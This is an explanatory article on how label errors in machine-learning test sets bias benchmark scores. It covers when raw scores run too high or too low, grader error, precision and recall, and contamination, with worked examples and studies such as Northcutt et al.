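# Label error and machine-learning benchmark scores: when raw scores are too high, and how to report corrected ones

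## What a benchmark score measures when the labels contain errors

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with recorded answers that researchers use to measure and compare models. The questions might be photographs to classify, e-mails to sort into spam and legitimate mail, or exam problems. A program gives the model every question, compares each output with the recorded answer, and reports the share that match as the benchmark score.

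A benchmark score measures how often a model agrees with an answer key. Because the key contains mistakes, this is only close to how often the model is right. Some researchers argue that scores that ignore these mistakes overstate how good models are, while others have corrected an answer key and found that scores went up. Both can be true, because benchmarks differ and "overstate" has more than one meaning.

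### Where labels come from and why some are wrong

To build a test set, researchers collect items, obtain an answer for each one, and keep the items out of the model's training data. Most of the problems come from the answers. In *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, Su (2024) counts anything that assigns answers to items as a labeller, whether it is a person, a sensor, a laboratory test, or another classifier (a model that sorts items into classes). Experts are the traditional choice, but they are scarce and expensive, so Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, looked at two cheaper substitutes. One was crowdsourcing, in which many people, mostly non-experts, label items online. The other used only labels that the competing classifiers themselves produced. Fixed rules can also assign labels. For example, a bank can mark every customer who falls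 three months behind on a loan as a defaulter without anyone reviewing the file.

*Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014), a survey of the field, traces wrong labels to four causes. The labeller may have too little information, as when a doctor lacks some of the test results. The labeller may make a mistake, and non-experts make more of them. The task may be subjective, as when experts reading an electrocardiogram seldom agree on exactly where a pattern begins and ends. Other errors have nothing to do with judgement, such as an accidental click on the "spam" button. The survey cites estimates that real-world databases contain around 5% encoding errors when nobody takes specific measures against them.

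Careful labelling reduces errors considerably. In spam filtering, the same survey puts the usual expert error rate between 3% and 7%, but experts who kept to one shared definition of spam when labelling test collections for the TREC evaluation exercises got it down to about 0.5%. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that labels from users' feedback or third-party adjudicators had higher error rates than the best spam filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source. If a filter errs on 1% of messages and the labels are independently wrong on 4%, about four in five disagreements between the filter and the labels are label errors.

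### The terms, with a worked example

A label is the answer a benchmark records for an item. The true answer is the one the label should record, if the question has one. A label error is a label that differs from the true answer, and the label error rate, *e*, is the share of test items with a wrong label. The raw score is computed against the labels as given. True accuracy is the share of items on which the model gives the true answer. Researchers can't calculate true accuracy directly from labels that contain errors, so they estimate it, and the estimate is called a corrected score. It usually relies on an audit, in which people or models that the researchers consider more reliable than the original labellers re-check the labels.

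In an invented example, a spam filter classifies 1,000 messages, of which 200 are spam. The labeller has marked 20 of the spam messages as legitimate and 20 legitimate messages as spam, so the label error rate *e* is 4%. The filter classifies 34 of the 40 mislabelled messages correctly and makes the same mistake as the label on the other six.

| Filter's decision | Label: spam | Label: legitimate | Truly spam | Truly legitimate |
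|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags as spam | 176 | 34 | 190 | 20 |
| Lets through | 24 | 766 | 10 | 780 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the answers used for scoring. Against the labels, it is (176 + 766)/1,000, or 94.2%, which is the raw score. Against the true answers, it is 97.0%.

Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare, since a filter that never flagged anything would score 80% here. Researchers therefore also report precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, and recall, the share of spam messages that the filter flags. Against the labels, precision is 176/210 (83.8%) and recall is 176/200 (88.0%). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. The filter's F1 is 85.9% against the labels and 92.7% against the true answers. The same 40 wrong labels therefore lower its measured accuracy by 2.8 points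 and its F1 by nearly 7. F1 falls further because it leaves out the 766 messages that were labeled legitimate and not flagged, so the errors make up a larger share of what it counts. The label error rate alone is therefore not enough to work out how far off a given metric is.

### Wrong labels, open questions and small samples

A label can be disputed without being wrong. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, points out that people often create classes by choosing a threshold on a continuous quantity. A bank might define a defaulter as a customer three months in arrears, but four months would be just as reasonable. A customer three and a half months behind is a defaulter under the first rule but not the second, and investigating the customer further won't settle which rule to use. Hand contrasts this with whether someone has a tumour, which is a matter of fact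 that a label can get wrong. An audit can correct that kind of error, but an auditor who changes a label that depends on an unsettled definition only replaces one defensible answer with another. True accuracy on that item has no meaning until someone chooses a definition. Annotators can disagree either because one of them has made a mistake or because the definition is unsettled.

Sampling error is separate from label error. A test set is a finite sample, so another 1,000 messages would have given the filter a slightly different score even if every label were correct. For a share *p* of *n* items, the usual standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 94.2% of 1,000, that is 0.74 percentage points, and the 95% interval, about two standard errors either side, runs from 92.8% to 95.6%. This interval excludes the filter's true accuracy on these messages, 97.0%. Collecting more messages reduces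 sampling error but not label error. If the researchers collected 100,000 messages and labelled them just as carelessly, the interval would shrink to roughly 94.1% to 94.3%, but the score would still be 2.8 points too low.

### Three meanings of "optimistic"

People who call benchmark scores optimistic may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

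In the plainest sense, a raw score is too high when it exceeds true accuracy. This happens when a model makes the same mistakes as the labels often enough, because each shared mistake is scored as correct. It doesn't happen with the filter above. But if another filter errs on 40 messages, and its answers match wrong labels on 26 of them, its true accuracy is 96.0% and its raw score is 97.2%.

A raw score's error bars can also be too narrow, because the usual interval assumes every label is correct and so leaves out the uncertainty that label errors add. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many test items with unreliable labels are worth one perfectly labelled item for estimating a classifier's error rate, and found that at realistic rates the number "can be surprisingly low". It is about 2.6 for a classifier that errs on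 3% of items when 4% of labels are wrong and the two kinds of mistake are independent. A test set of 1,000 items then gives about as precise an estimate as 390 correctly labelled ones, a real but tolerable loss. But this calculation assumes the label error rate is known. If a random audit of 100 items finds four wrong labels, the rate probably lies between about 1% and 10%, and the error bars of any corrected score should include that uncertainty.

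Label errors can also change how models rank. The rival filter has a higher raw score than the original (97.2% against 94.2%) but lower true accuracy (96.0% against 97.0%), so a leaderboard would put them in the wrong order. Label errors that lower every model's score by a similar amount do not change the order, so an answer key can be poor for measuring accuracy yet adequate for ranking models. Jung and Lease therefore estimate relative and absolute performance separately.

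### Early work on unreliable answer keys

Statisticians met this problem in medicine before machine-learning benchmarks existed. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) considers patient records compiled from several clinicians who may disagree, with no access to the patient's true response. Its method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the truth for each patient, such as the share of clinicians who gave each answer. It then estimates how often each clinician errs and in what way, revises the guess by giving reliable clinicians more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The procedure assumes that clinicians err independently of one another once the true answer is fixed. If they share a misconception, it treats their agreement as evidence of reliability. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han,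 Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) calls the model "justifiably popular" but adds terms for the difficulty of individual items, which the original lacks.

Dawid and Skene were studying patients and clinicians, and had no classifier to test. In 1994, *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*, by Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues, extended their method to testing one, using radar images of Venus. The Magellan spacecraft had sent back more than 30,000 images containing perhaps a million small volcanoes. A geologist would have needed about ten years to mark them all by hand, so there was interest in an algorithm, but it was hard to test because nobody could go to Venus to check where the volcanoes were. Even the same geologist could produce different lists from the same image on different days.

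Four geologists marked 269 possible volcanoes in four images and sorted each into one of five types. After long discussion, the team gave each type a probability of being a volcano. The probabilities ranged from 0.98 for candidates with three telltale features clearly visible, through 0.60 for those with no summit pit but some sign of flanks or a circular outline, down to zero. Smyth and colleagues then plotted detections against false alarms in two ways. One plot used a list agreed on by two scientists and counted everything on it as a volcano. The other used probabilities inferred from the individual geologists' labels, so that marking a candidate that had a 0.6 probability of being a volcano counted as 0.6 of a detection and 0.4 of a false alarm. They called the plot based on the agreed list "optimistic". Measured performance was lower under the probabilistic scoring, and at low false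 alarm rates it fell more for the algorithm than for the geologists.

People who say that ignoring label error inflates scores often have this sort of result in mind. It supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because there was no true count of volcanoes to compare with. Some of the drop also comes from the scoring method, which counts 0.4 of a false alarm against even a flawless detector for each candidate it marks that has a 0.6 probability of being a volcano. The paper attributes the algorithm's larger drop to poor probability estimates. But the algorithm had been both trained and scored on the agreed list, so it may also have learned that list's peculiarities. The result is better evidence of unjustified confidence, in people as well as machines, than of a known amount of inflation.

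Hand's 2006 essay argued more broadly that much of the reported advance in classifiers "may well be illusory". On ten randomly selected data sets, linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936, achieved at least 85% of the best published method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. The remaining differences were small. On one data set of congressional votes, the error rates were 4.6% for linear discriminant analysis and 2.7% for the best method. Hand argued that gaps of this size can disappear once one accounts for factors the comparison leaves out, including populations that change over time, unrepresentative samples, shifting class definitions and wrong labels.

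Wrong labels play a smaller part in the argument than one might expect from this, and Hand discusses them mainly as a problem for training. Suppose there are two classes and a proportion δ of each carries the other's label. If the true odds that a case belongs to class 1 are *r*, a model that learns faithfully from these labels will arrive at odds of

*r\** = (*r* + ε)/(ε*r* + 1), where ε = δ/(1 − δ).

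Swapped labels pull the odds towards even. With 5% of labels swapped, true odds of 20 to 1 come out as just under 10 to 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the cut-off sits at even odds and decisions don't change. But a user who acts only at 15 to 1 or better will now pass over cases that deserved action. None of this shows that a raw test score exceeds true accuracy. Hand's case bears on the error bars and the ranking, because a two-point lead means little when unexamined sources of doubt are just as large.

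Research on testing with unreliable labels remained scarce. In a 2014 survey mostly about training on bad labels, Frénay and Verleysen observed that the difficulty of validating models with such labels was "seldom mentioned in the literature". Frénay and Kabán mentioned it in one sentence of *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (2014), noting that performance measures can be poorly estimated. Ten years after the survey, Su repeated its remark and listed only four earlier works on testing, compared with long tables of work on training.

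Su compares the task to grading a multiple-choice quiz with answer keys from teaching assistants who have poor handwriting. A grader who also treats the student's answers as evidence of the correct ones can estimate the grade better than one who relies on the keys alone. How much the student's answers help depends on knowing how the mistakes arise. In earlier work, Holodnak and colleagues (2018) compared ways of estimating accuracy from several labellers and found that methods which assume independent labellers became less reliable as the labellers' mistakes grew more alike.

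## When a raw score is too low and when it is too high

Only items with wrong labels can make a raw score differ from true accuracy, because a correct label gives the model the same credit under both measures. If the model answers a mislabeled item correctly, it is marked wrong and the raw score is too low. If its answer matches the wrong label, it is marked right and the raw score is too high. Any other answer is wrong under both measures and creates no difference.

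| Label | Model's answer | Adds to raw score | Adds to true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The true answer | Yes | Yes |
| Right | A wrong answer | No | No |
| Wrong | The true answer | No | Yes |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer as the label | Yes | No |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | No | No |

Among the wrongly labelled items, let the recovery rate, *r*, be the share on which the model gives the true answer, and the repeat rate, *s*, the share on which it gives the same wrong answer as the label. Everything else in the table cancels, which leaves

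raw score − true accuracy = *e*(*s* − *r*).

A raw score is therefore too high only if the model repeats wrong labels more often than it gives the correct answers for the mislabelled items. The first spam filter in the earlier example classified 34 of the 40 mislabelled messages correctly and repeated the wrong label on the other six, so its gap is 4% × (0.15 − 0.85), or −2.8 points. The second filter repeated the wrong label on 26, so its gap is 4% × (0.65 − 0.35), or +1.2 points.

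Padró and Màrquez (1998), in *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Taggers*, worked out an equivalent formula for programs that label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. The standard test text, from the *Wall Street Journal*, was labeled inconsistently. For example, "requested" in "the requested information" was labeled a participle, but "married" in "married women" was labeled an adjective, although the two phrases have the same structure.

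### How large the gap can be

The two rates can't add up to more than 1, so the gap never exceeds *e* in either direction. If 3% of labels are wrong, no model's raw score is off by more than three points. In Padró and Màrquez's example, a tagger scores 93% on ambiguous words against labels with 3% errors, so its true accuracy is between 90% and 96%.

They thought the extremes of that range were unlikely, since the tagger would have to repeat every wrong label to reach the bottom. For another tagger, with a raw score of 92.8%, they assumed that it did at least as well as random guessing on the mislabelled words, but no better than it did on the other words. An ambiguous word had 2.5 possible tags on average, so guessing would find the true tag 40% of the time. That narrowed the range to between 92.2% and 95.6%, so the raw score could be anywhere from 0.6 points too high to 2.8 points too low.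 The lower limit depends on the guessing assumption, which fails if the tagger has learned the text's systematic mistakes.

A very high raw score is evidence that the model is repeating wrong labels. A model that never repeats a wrong label is marked wrong on every wrongly labelled item, so it can't score above 1 − *e*. *TamilEOT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, applies this test to its own labels, which are right on an estimated 97.1% of test clips. A score much above 97.1% would mean the model was repeating wrong labels. The score still might not be too high, because the model might give the true answer on more of the wrongly labelled clips than it gives the wrong label. The raw score is certain to be too high only above 1 − *e*/2, or about 98.5% here, since the model must then have repeated more than half of the wrong labels.

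The best model on the benchmark scored 86.1%, far from either limit. If the estimate of label accuracy is right, the model's true accuracy is between about 83% and 89%. But the estimate is rough, because it extrapolates from 197 clips checked by one listener, who was wrong about three of them.

### When the mistakes are independent

To say more than this, one needs to know something about *s* and *r*. The usual starting point is to assume that model and label go wrong without regard to each other. Suppose there are two classes and the model has the same accuracy, *a*, on wrongly labelled items as on all the others. Then *r* = *a*. With only two classes, any mistake on a wrongly labelled item must match the label, so *s* = 1 − *a*. Putting these into the formula gives

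raw score = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

A model that is right 90% of the time scores 86% against labels that are wrong 5% of the time. It loses 4.5 points on items where it was right and the label was wrong, and gains half a point where both made the same mistake. The two effects balance when the model's accuracy is 50%, which is chance on a two-class task. If a model is more likely than not to be right on the mislabelled items, independent label errors lower its score, and the claim that label error inflates scores is false.

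Lam and Stork derived the two-class relationship in terms of error rates. They also gave upper and lower bounds on the true error rate when the independence assumption fails. According to Su, Carlotto (2009) related true and measured accuracy for any number of classes.

Label errors lower the scores of better models more, by up to the full *e* for a perfect model. This is why Cormack and Kołcz regarded users' labels as acceptable for training spam filters but a problem for testing them. If 4% of labels had independent errors, a filter that errs on 1% of messages would have a measured error rate of 4.9%, nearly five times the true rate.

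With *K* classes, the simplest assumption is that both the labels' mistakes and the model's spread evenly over the *K* − 1 wrong answers. A model that errs on a wrongly labelled item then matches the label only once in *K* − 1 times, and

raw score = *a* − *e*(*Ka* − 1)/(*K* − 1).

If mistakes are spread evenly over *K* classes, the break-even point is 1/*K*, which is again chance. The model with 90% accuracy and 5% label error scores 85.6% with ten classes and 85.5% with a thousand, slightly less than with two, because a wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong label by accident. Real mistakes aren't spread evenly, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If every item had a single tempting wrong answer, the break-even point would return to 50%. But whatever the number of classes, a model's raw score can't be too high if the model gives the true answer on more than half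 of the wrongly labelled items.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, did without the assumption of even spreading. They assumed that the chance of each label depends only on an item's true class, and that within every class the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one. They proved that the highest expected raw score is then 1 − *e*, that a perfect classifier attains it, and that a classifier whose expected score approaches this maximum must also approach perfect accuracy. (On a small test set, luck can carry a score past the limit.)

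Two labellers can err at the same rate and still err independently, because independence depends on which items they get wrong. In one toy example, labels are wrong a quarter of the time, and a classifier that fits a small training sample exactly, mistakes included, ends up with a true accuracy of 75%, the same as the labels. But a fresh set of labels would have mistakes independent of its own, so the classifier's expected raw score on those labels is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. Copying mistakes from the training labels raises a model's raw score only if the test labels contain the same mistakes.

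Even when a classifier does better than chance overall, its raw score can be too high, because label errors often fall mainly in one class and the effect depends on the classifier's accuracy in that class. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a classifier detects only 30% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the healthy. Its accuracy is 92.1%, and its decisions carry information about who is ill. Now suppose the labels independently miss 30% of the ill patients, which makes *e* 3%. The classifier also misses 70% of the patients whom the labels miss, so its raw score rises to 93.3%. This happens without any shared cause of error, because the labels and the classifier both tend to overlook the same class. People and models often miss rare cases, so this exception deserves to be taken seriously.

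### When a grader marks the answers

On some benchmarks there is no fixed label to match. The model writes out an answer, and a person or another language model marks it right or wrong. If the grader rejects a share *f* of correct answers and accepts a share *g* of incorrect ones, then

measured score − true accuracy = *g*(1 − *a*) − *fa*.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives this expression for human graders and adds that even small error rates produce a systematic bias when the evaluation is large. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, express the same bias for language-model graders as a break-even point, *g*/(*f* + *g*). The measured score is too high when true accuracy is below this point and too low when it is above. For a two-class answer key with independent errors, *f* and *g* both equal *e*, so the break-even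 point is 50%.

A grader's two error rates can differ, so the break-even point can be far from chance. Lee and colleagues give the example of a lenient grader that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score equals the model's true accuracy when that accuracy is 75%. A model that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%.

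In *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It*, Goldberg simulated stricter judges, who accept 5% of negative cases and reject 10% of positive ones. The true share of positive cases was 70%, but the judges' average over 100,000 simulated samples was 64%. The usual error bars on a sample of 1,000, about three points either side, excluded the true value. Goldberg also points out that judges always make a model look worse than it is if their only mistake is rejecting correct answers, and better if their only mistake is accepting incorrect ones.

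Raw scores are therefore more likely to be too high on hard benchmarks with free-form answers. Models rarely do worse than chance on a multiple-choice test, but a model may well answer only 10% of very hard free-form problems correctly. If the grader accepts 5% of incorrect answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, that model scores 14%, because the wrongly accepted answers add 4.5 points and the wrongly rejected ones subtract only 0.5.

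### Precision and recall

A label error rate of 1% can change accuracy by at most one percentage point, but it can change precision and recall by much more, because each divides by a much smaller group of items. For example, a perfect model tested on 10,000 items, of which 100 are positive, flags exactly those 100. The table shows its scores under two kinds of labelling mistake.

| Mistake in the labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
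|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of negatives marked positive | 99 | 99.0% | 100% | 50.3% |
| 20% of positives left unlabelled | 20 | 99.8% | 80% | 100% |

In the first row, the labels contain 199 positives, of which 99 are false. The model correctly does not flag those 99, but the scoring counts each one as a miss. In the second row, the model flags 20 real positives that the labellers overlooked, and the scoring counts them as false alarms. A perfect model's measured recall therefore equals the labels' precision, and its measured precision equals the labels' recall.

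For an imperfect model with independent errors, let *v* be the share of labelled positives that are truly positive. Then

measured recall = *v* × true recall + (1 − *v*) × false-alarm rate,

where the false-alarm rate is the share of true negatives that the model flags. This is a weighted average of two numbers, and for any useful model the second is smaller. Independent errors can therefore lower recall or leave it alone, but they can't raise it. They leave it alone when the labels contain no false positives, since the labelled positives are then a fair sample of the real ones.

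Measured precision is the true precision times the share of positives that the labels catch, plus the share of flags that are wrong times the rate at which the labels mark negatives as positive. If 90% of a model's flags are right, and the labels miss 20% of the positives but never mark a negative as positive, measured precision is 72%. Measured precision is too high only if the labels also mark enough of the model's wrong flags as positive.

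Data sets with unlabelled positives are common enough to have their own branch of research, *positive-unlabeled learning*. In these data sets, some positives are labelled and everything else, positive or negative, is not. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) compared measured and corrected performance on a varied group of data sets and found that treating the unlabelled items as negatives typically made classifiers look worse than they were.

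The share *v* depends on prevalence, meaning how common the positives are. When positives are rare, even a small error rate among the many negatives can produce more wrong positive labels than correct ones. The same model and the same quality of labelling will therefore give different measured recall in different populations. Simulations in Foody (2023), *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, showed that recall, precision, F1 and several other measures shifted with prevalence when the labels were imperfect. The common belief that recall doesn't depend on prevalence holds only for perfect labels.

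### A simulation of labels written by language models

This matters in medical imaging, where radiologists write their findings as free text, so researchers testing an imaging model on many scans increasingly use a language model to turn the reports into labels. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated how errors in such labels affect a diagnostic model's measured performance.

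Each simulation had 10,000 synthetic cases, with the disease present in 10%, 30%, 70% or 90% of them. The researchers varied the labels' sensitivity (the medical name for recall) and specificity (the share of negatives correctly identified) separately, from 90% to 100% in one-point steps, for 121 combinations. These rates are plausible given earlier work the researchers cite, in which GPT-4 agreed with experts on 95–98% of cancer findings in CT reports.

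The simulation began with a perfect model. At 10% prevalence, labels that caught every real case but had a specificity of only 90% reduced the model's measured recall to about 53%, because they added 900 false positives to the 1,000 real cases. (The abstract gives the specificity as 95%, but the results section gives 90%, which matches the arithmetic. At 95%, measured recall would be 69%.) The model's measured specificity stayed above 98%. At 30% prevalence, the lowest measured recall was 79.4%. At 90% prevalence, the pattern reversed. Measured recall stayed high, but missed cases in the labels could reduce measured specificity to about 53%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, a separate simulation study, found the same reversal, with measured sensitivity (recall) often too low for rare conditions and measured specificity typically too low for common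 ones.

Chavoshi and colleagues then set the model's true sensitivity and specificity to 95%. For each combination of label error rates, they calculated the best and worst scores the model could get, depending on how far its mistakes overlapped with those in the labels. They also ran 5,000 random trials per combination in which the two sets of mistakes were independent.

At 10% prevalence, the best and worst values for recall were up to 37 points apart. The range was widest, from about 63% to 100%, when the labels had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The range for specificity was never wider than six points. Recall varied less at 30% prevalence.

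In many combinations, even the best possible measured recall was below the true 95%. This happened whenever the labels' specificity was below 95% at 10% prevalence (55 of the 121 combinations) or below 93% at 30% prevalence (33 of the 121), because the labels then contain more false positives than the model produces. At a label specificity of 94%, for example, the labels contain 540 false positives and the model produces only 450. Even if all 450 matched errors in the labels, the model would still appear to miss the other 90.

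With better labels, whether the raw score is too low or too high depends on how the labels' errors overlap with the model's, but in the random trials it was still usually too low. The weighted average above shows why. If the labels and the model both have 95% sensitivity and specificity, *v* is 68% at 10% prevalence, and the model's recall appears to be 66% instead of 95%. Chavoshi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models with true rates of 90% and 98%, and concluded that underestimation is "not just possible, but likely, under realistic labeling errors". In the range where even the best case is too low, "likely" is, if anything, too weak. Elsewhere, their conclusion depends on the labels' errors being independent of the model's, which they acknowledge may not be true of real language models and real diagnostic models.

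### Shared errors can reverse the direction

An example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows how much depends on that assumption. A fifth of the patients have typhoid, and the reference test detects only half of them, though it never gives a false positive. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. If the tests err independently, the new test's measured sensitivity is still 80%, but its measured specificity is 82.2%. If the two tests' results instead have a correlation of 0.4 among the ill patients, measured sensitivity rises to 96.0%, because the patients whom the reference test detects are no longer a fair sample of the ill. Most of them are easy for both tests to detect, and the hard cases that both tests miss are not counted as the new test's errors. Measured specificity is 84.0%, so the same labels overstate the new test's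 sensitivity and understate its specificity.

*Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data* found a similar reversal in maps made from satellite images. A 10% error in the reference data lowered measured recall by 18.5% when the errors were independent and raised it by 12.3% when they were correlated.

Foody's simulations include a more extreme case, in which a classifier with no more skill than a coin toss obtained a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of how strongly a classifier's decisions correlate with the labels. When errors are independent, this coefficient equals the classifier's correlation with the truth multiplied by the labels' correlation with the truth. A coin toss has zero correlation with the truth, so independent errors would give a coefficient of zero, and all of the apparent skill must come from mistakes that the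 classifier and the labels share.

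## How models come to repeat label errors

A raw score exceeds true accuracy only when, on mislabeled items, the model repeats the wrong label more often than it gives the correct answer. Independent mistakes rarely produce this, so the model's mistakes are usually connected to the label errors. The connection can come from the training data, a leak of the test, a language model that wrote the answer key, or items that mislead almost anyone who tries them.

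### Training and test labels from the same source

Researchers often label one large collection and then split it into a training set and a test set. If the labellers misunderstood a class, the same mistake appears in both sets. A model can learn the mistake from the training set and be marked correct for repeating it on the test set, without seeing any test items beforehand. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, warned that high accuracy on such an "independent" test set may only mean that the method has fitted the systematic errors well. Testing on a different part of the data doesn't help, because every part has the same systematic errors.

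Models can learn errors from labelling rules as well as from human labellers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced many wrong labels to such rules. RM-Bench, a benchmark for models that judge which of two answers is better, pairs a short "better" answer with a long, well-formatted "worse" one that contains a planted error. Sometimes the shortening ruined the better answer. For the question "How do you make escargot?", the answer labelled better was a one-sentence summary and the one labelled worse was a full recipe. A model trained on pairs made by the same rule could learn to prefer the summary.

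The direct way to test for this cause is to change only the training labels and see what happens to the repeated errors. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, did roughly this for the task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They had GPT-5.5 relabel the standard training text, where it disagreed with 21% of the old labels, and retrained three older systems on the result. The systems improved by 2.4 to 3.4 points on the original test labels and by 5.3 to 6.2 points on test labels that other researchers had since corrected. The larger gain on corrected labels is what one would expect if the old training labels had taught the systems some of the test set's mistakes. The gains came on words used in a sense other than the first one the dictionary lists, and accuracy on first-sense words fell slightly, so before retraining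 the systems had probably learned to default to the first sense too often.

Lexicographers working with the team also changed 211 test labels. Two of the older systems, ConSeC and BEM, had each matched 79 of the discarded labels (37%), while GPT-5.5 had matched five and Claude Fable 5 had matched 17. Part of the gap comes from how the labels were selected, because the lexicographers reviewed only those that a panel of language models had disputed. GPT-5.5 helped to choose them and Claude Fable 5 did not, so Claude Fable 5's 8% is the fairer comparison. Even ConSeC gave the correct answer for 113 of the 211, more than the 79 where it matched the error, so these errors lowered its raw score too.

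### Ten test sets and the reversal of NASNet and ResNet-18

The best-known evidence that models repeat label errors comes from image classification. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used data sets (six image, three text and one audio) for wrong test labels.

They flagged possible label errors with a method called confident learning. A classifier that has not trained on an item's label gives the item a probability for every class. For each class, the method averages the probabilities the classifier gives that class across the items labelled with it. If an item's probability for a different class reaches that class's average, the method counts the item as a likely member of that class. It uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flags that many items, starting with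 those where the classifier most strongly favours another class.

Five crowd workers then compared each flagged item with examples of the labelled class and of the class the classifier proposed. For the two largest sets, they checked only a sample of the flagged items. If fewer than three workers chose the original label, the researchers counted it as wrong. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this test. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the sets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (doodles). In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, the workers rejected 2,916 labels, or nearly 6%.

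These are minimum figures because the workers saw only flagged items. Experts who checked 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs found a problem with 16% of them, which would put the total nearer 20%. The experts spent 67 seconds on each photograph, compared with the crowd's five. But in more than half of the cases they found, the label was correct and the picture also showed something from another class.

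Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 pre-trained models. Removing the errors barely changed the models' ranking on the whole ImageNet validation set, but the ranking changed drastically on the 1,428 photographs where the workers had agreed on a different label.

| Model | Repeat rate | Recovery rate | Rank on original labels | Rank on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
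| ResNet-50 (Keras version) | 14.9% | 66.8% | 9 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch version) | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |

NASNet, a large model, repeated three times as many wrong labels as the much smaller ResNet-18. But all 34 models gave the true answer far more often than they repeated the wrong label, so every raw score on these photographs was too low. The photographs make up 2.9% of the validation set once ambiguous photographs are removed. By the gap formula, their wrong labels lowered NASNet's raw score by 1.4 points and ResNet-18's by 2.2. This gives NASNet a relative advantage of less than a point, which is far too small to reorder models whose scores are well apart.

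The researchers removed correctly labelled photographs at random, raising the share of mislabelled ones, to see how common errors would have to be before the order flipped. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected labels when that share reached 9%, about six points above the actual figure. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 after a rise of five points. The CIFAR-10 result is based on only 18 photographs, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 seven. Both results also assume that a messier data set would contain more errors of the same sort.

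Northcutt and colleagues suggested that the bigger models repeated more errors because they fit the systematic errors in the training labels more closely, or because researchers had picked newer designs for their scores on these same test labels, but they left the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, since two versions of ResNet-50 came 2nd and 28th and the old, weak AlexNet came last. The method of flagging also matters, because the classifier that proposed the ImageNet corrections was itself a ResNet-50, which may have favoured models that resemble it. A classifier that repeats a wrong label also doesn't flag it, so the true repeat rates are probably higher than the table shows. Using several classifiers doesn't solve this if they all repeat the same errors, as Brodley and Friedl showed for majority voting.

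### Test items in the training data

A model may also repeat a wrong label because it saw that label in training, a problem researchers call contamination. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) summarises how this usually happens. Developers gather training text from the web, where benchmarks are posted, and from requests sent to their own models, which can include test questions. They also use large models to write training data for smaller ones, which makes leaks harder to avoid.

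Contamination inflates a model's score by letting it repeat both wrong labels and correct answers it would otherwise have missed. Suppose a model would answer 80% of new questions correctly but has memorised an entire answer key in which 5% of the labels are wrong. It scores 100%, but its true accuracy on the test is 95%. The score is 20 points higher than the model's accuracy on new questions. Five of those points come from label error. The other 15 come from memorised correct answers, and correcting the key will not remove them.

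Wrong labels can help detect a leaked answer key, because a model is unlikely to arrive at an arbitrary wrong answer by itself. One problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, is to find how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key gives 150, but the correct answer is 240. A model that writes 150 without being given answer options has probably seen the key. Northcutt and colleagues proposed keeping a secret set of corrected errors for this purpose.

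Philippov and colleagues used their 211 changed labels to test whether GPT-5.5 was reciting the published labels. If it had been, correcting them should have lowered its score, but it gained 190 items and lost five. This is good evidence that it wasn't reciting the published labels for those 211 items. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the key, because a wrong label that the panel's models had all memorised would not have prompted a dispute, so the lexicographers would never have seen it.

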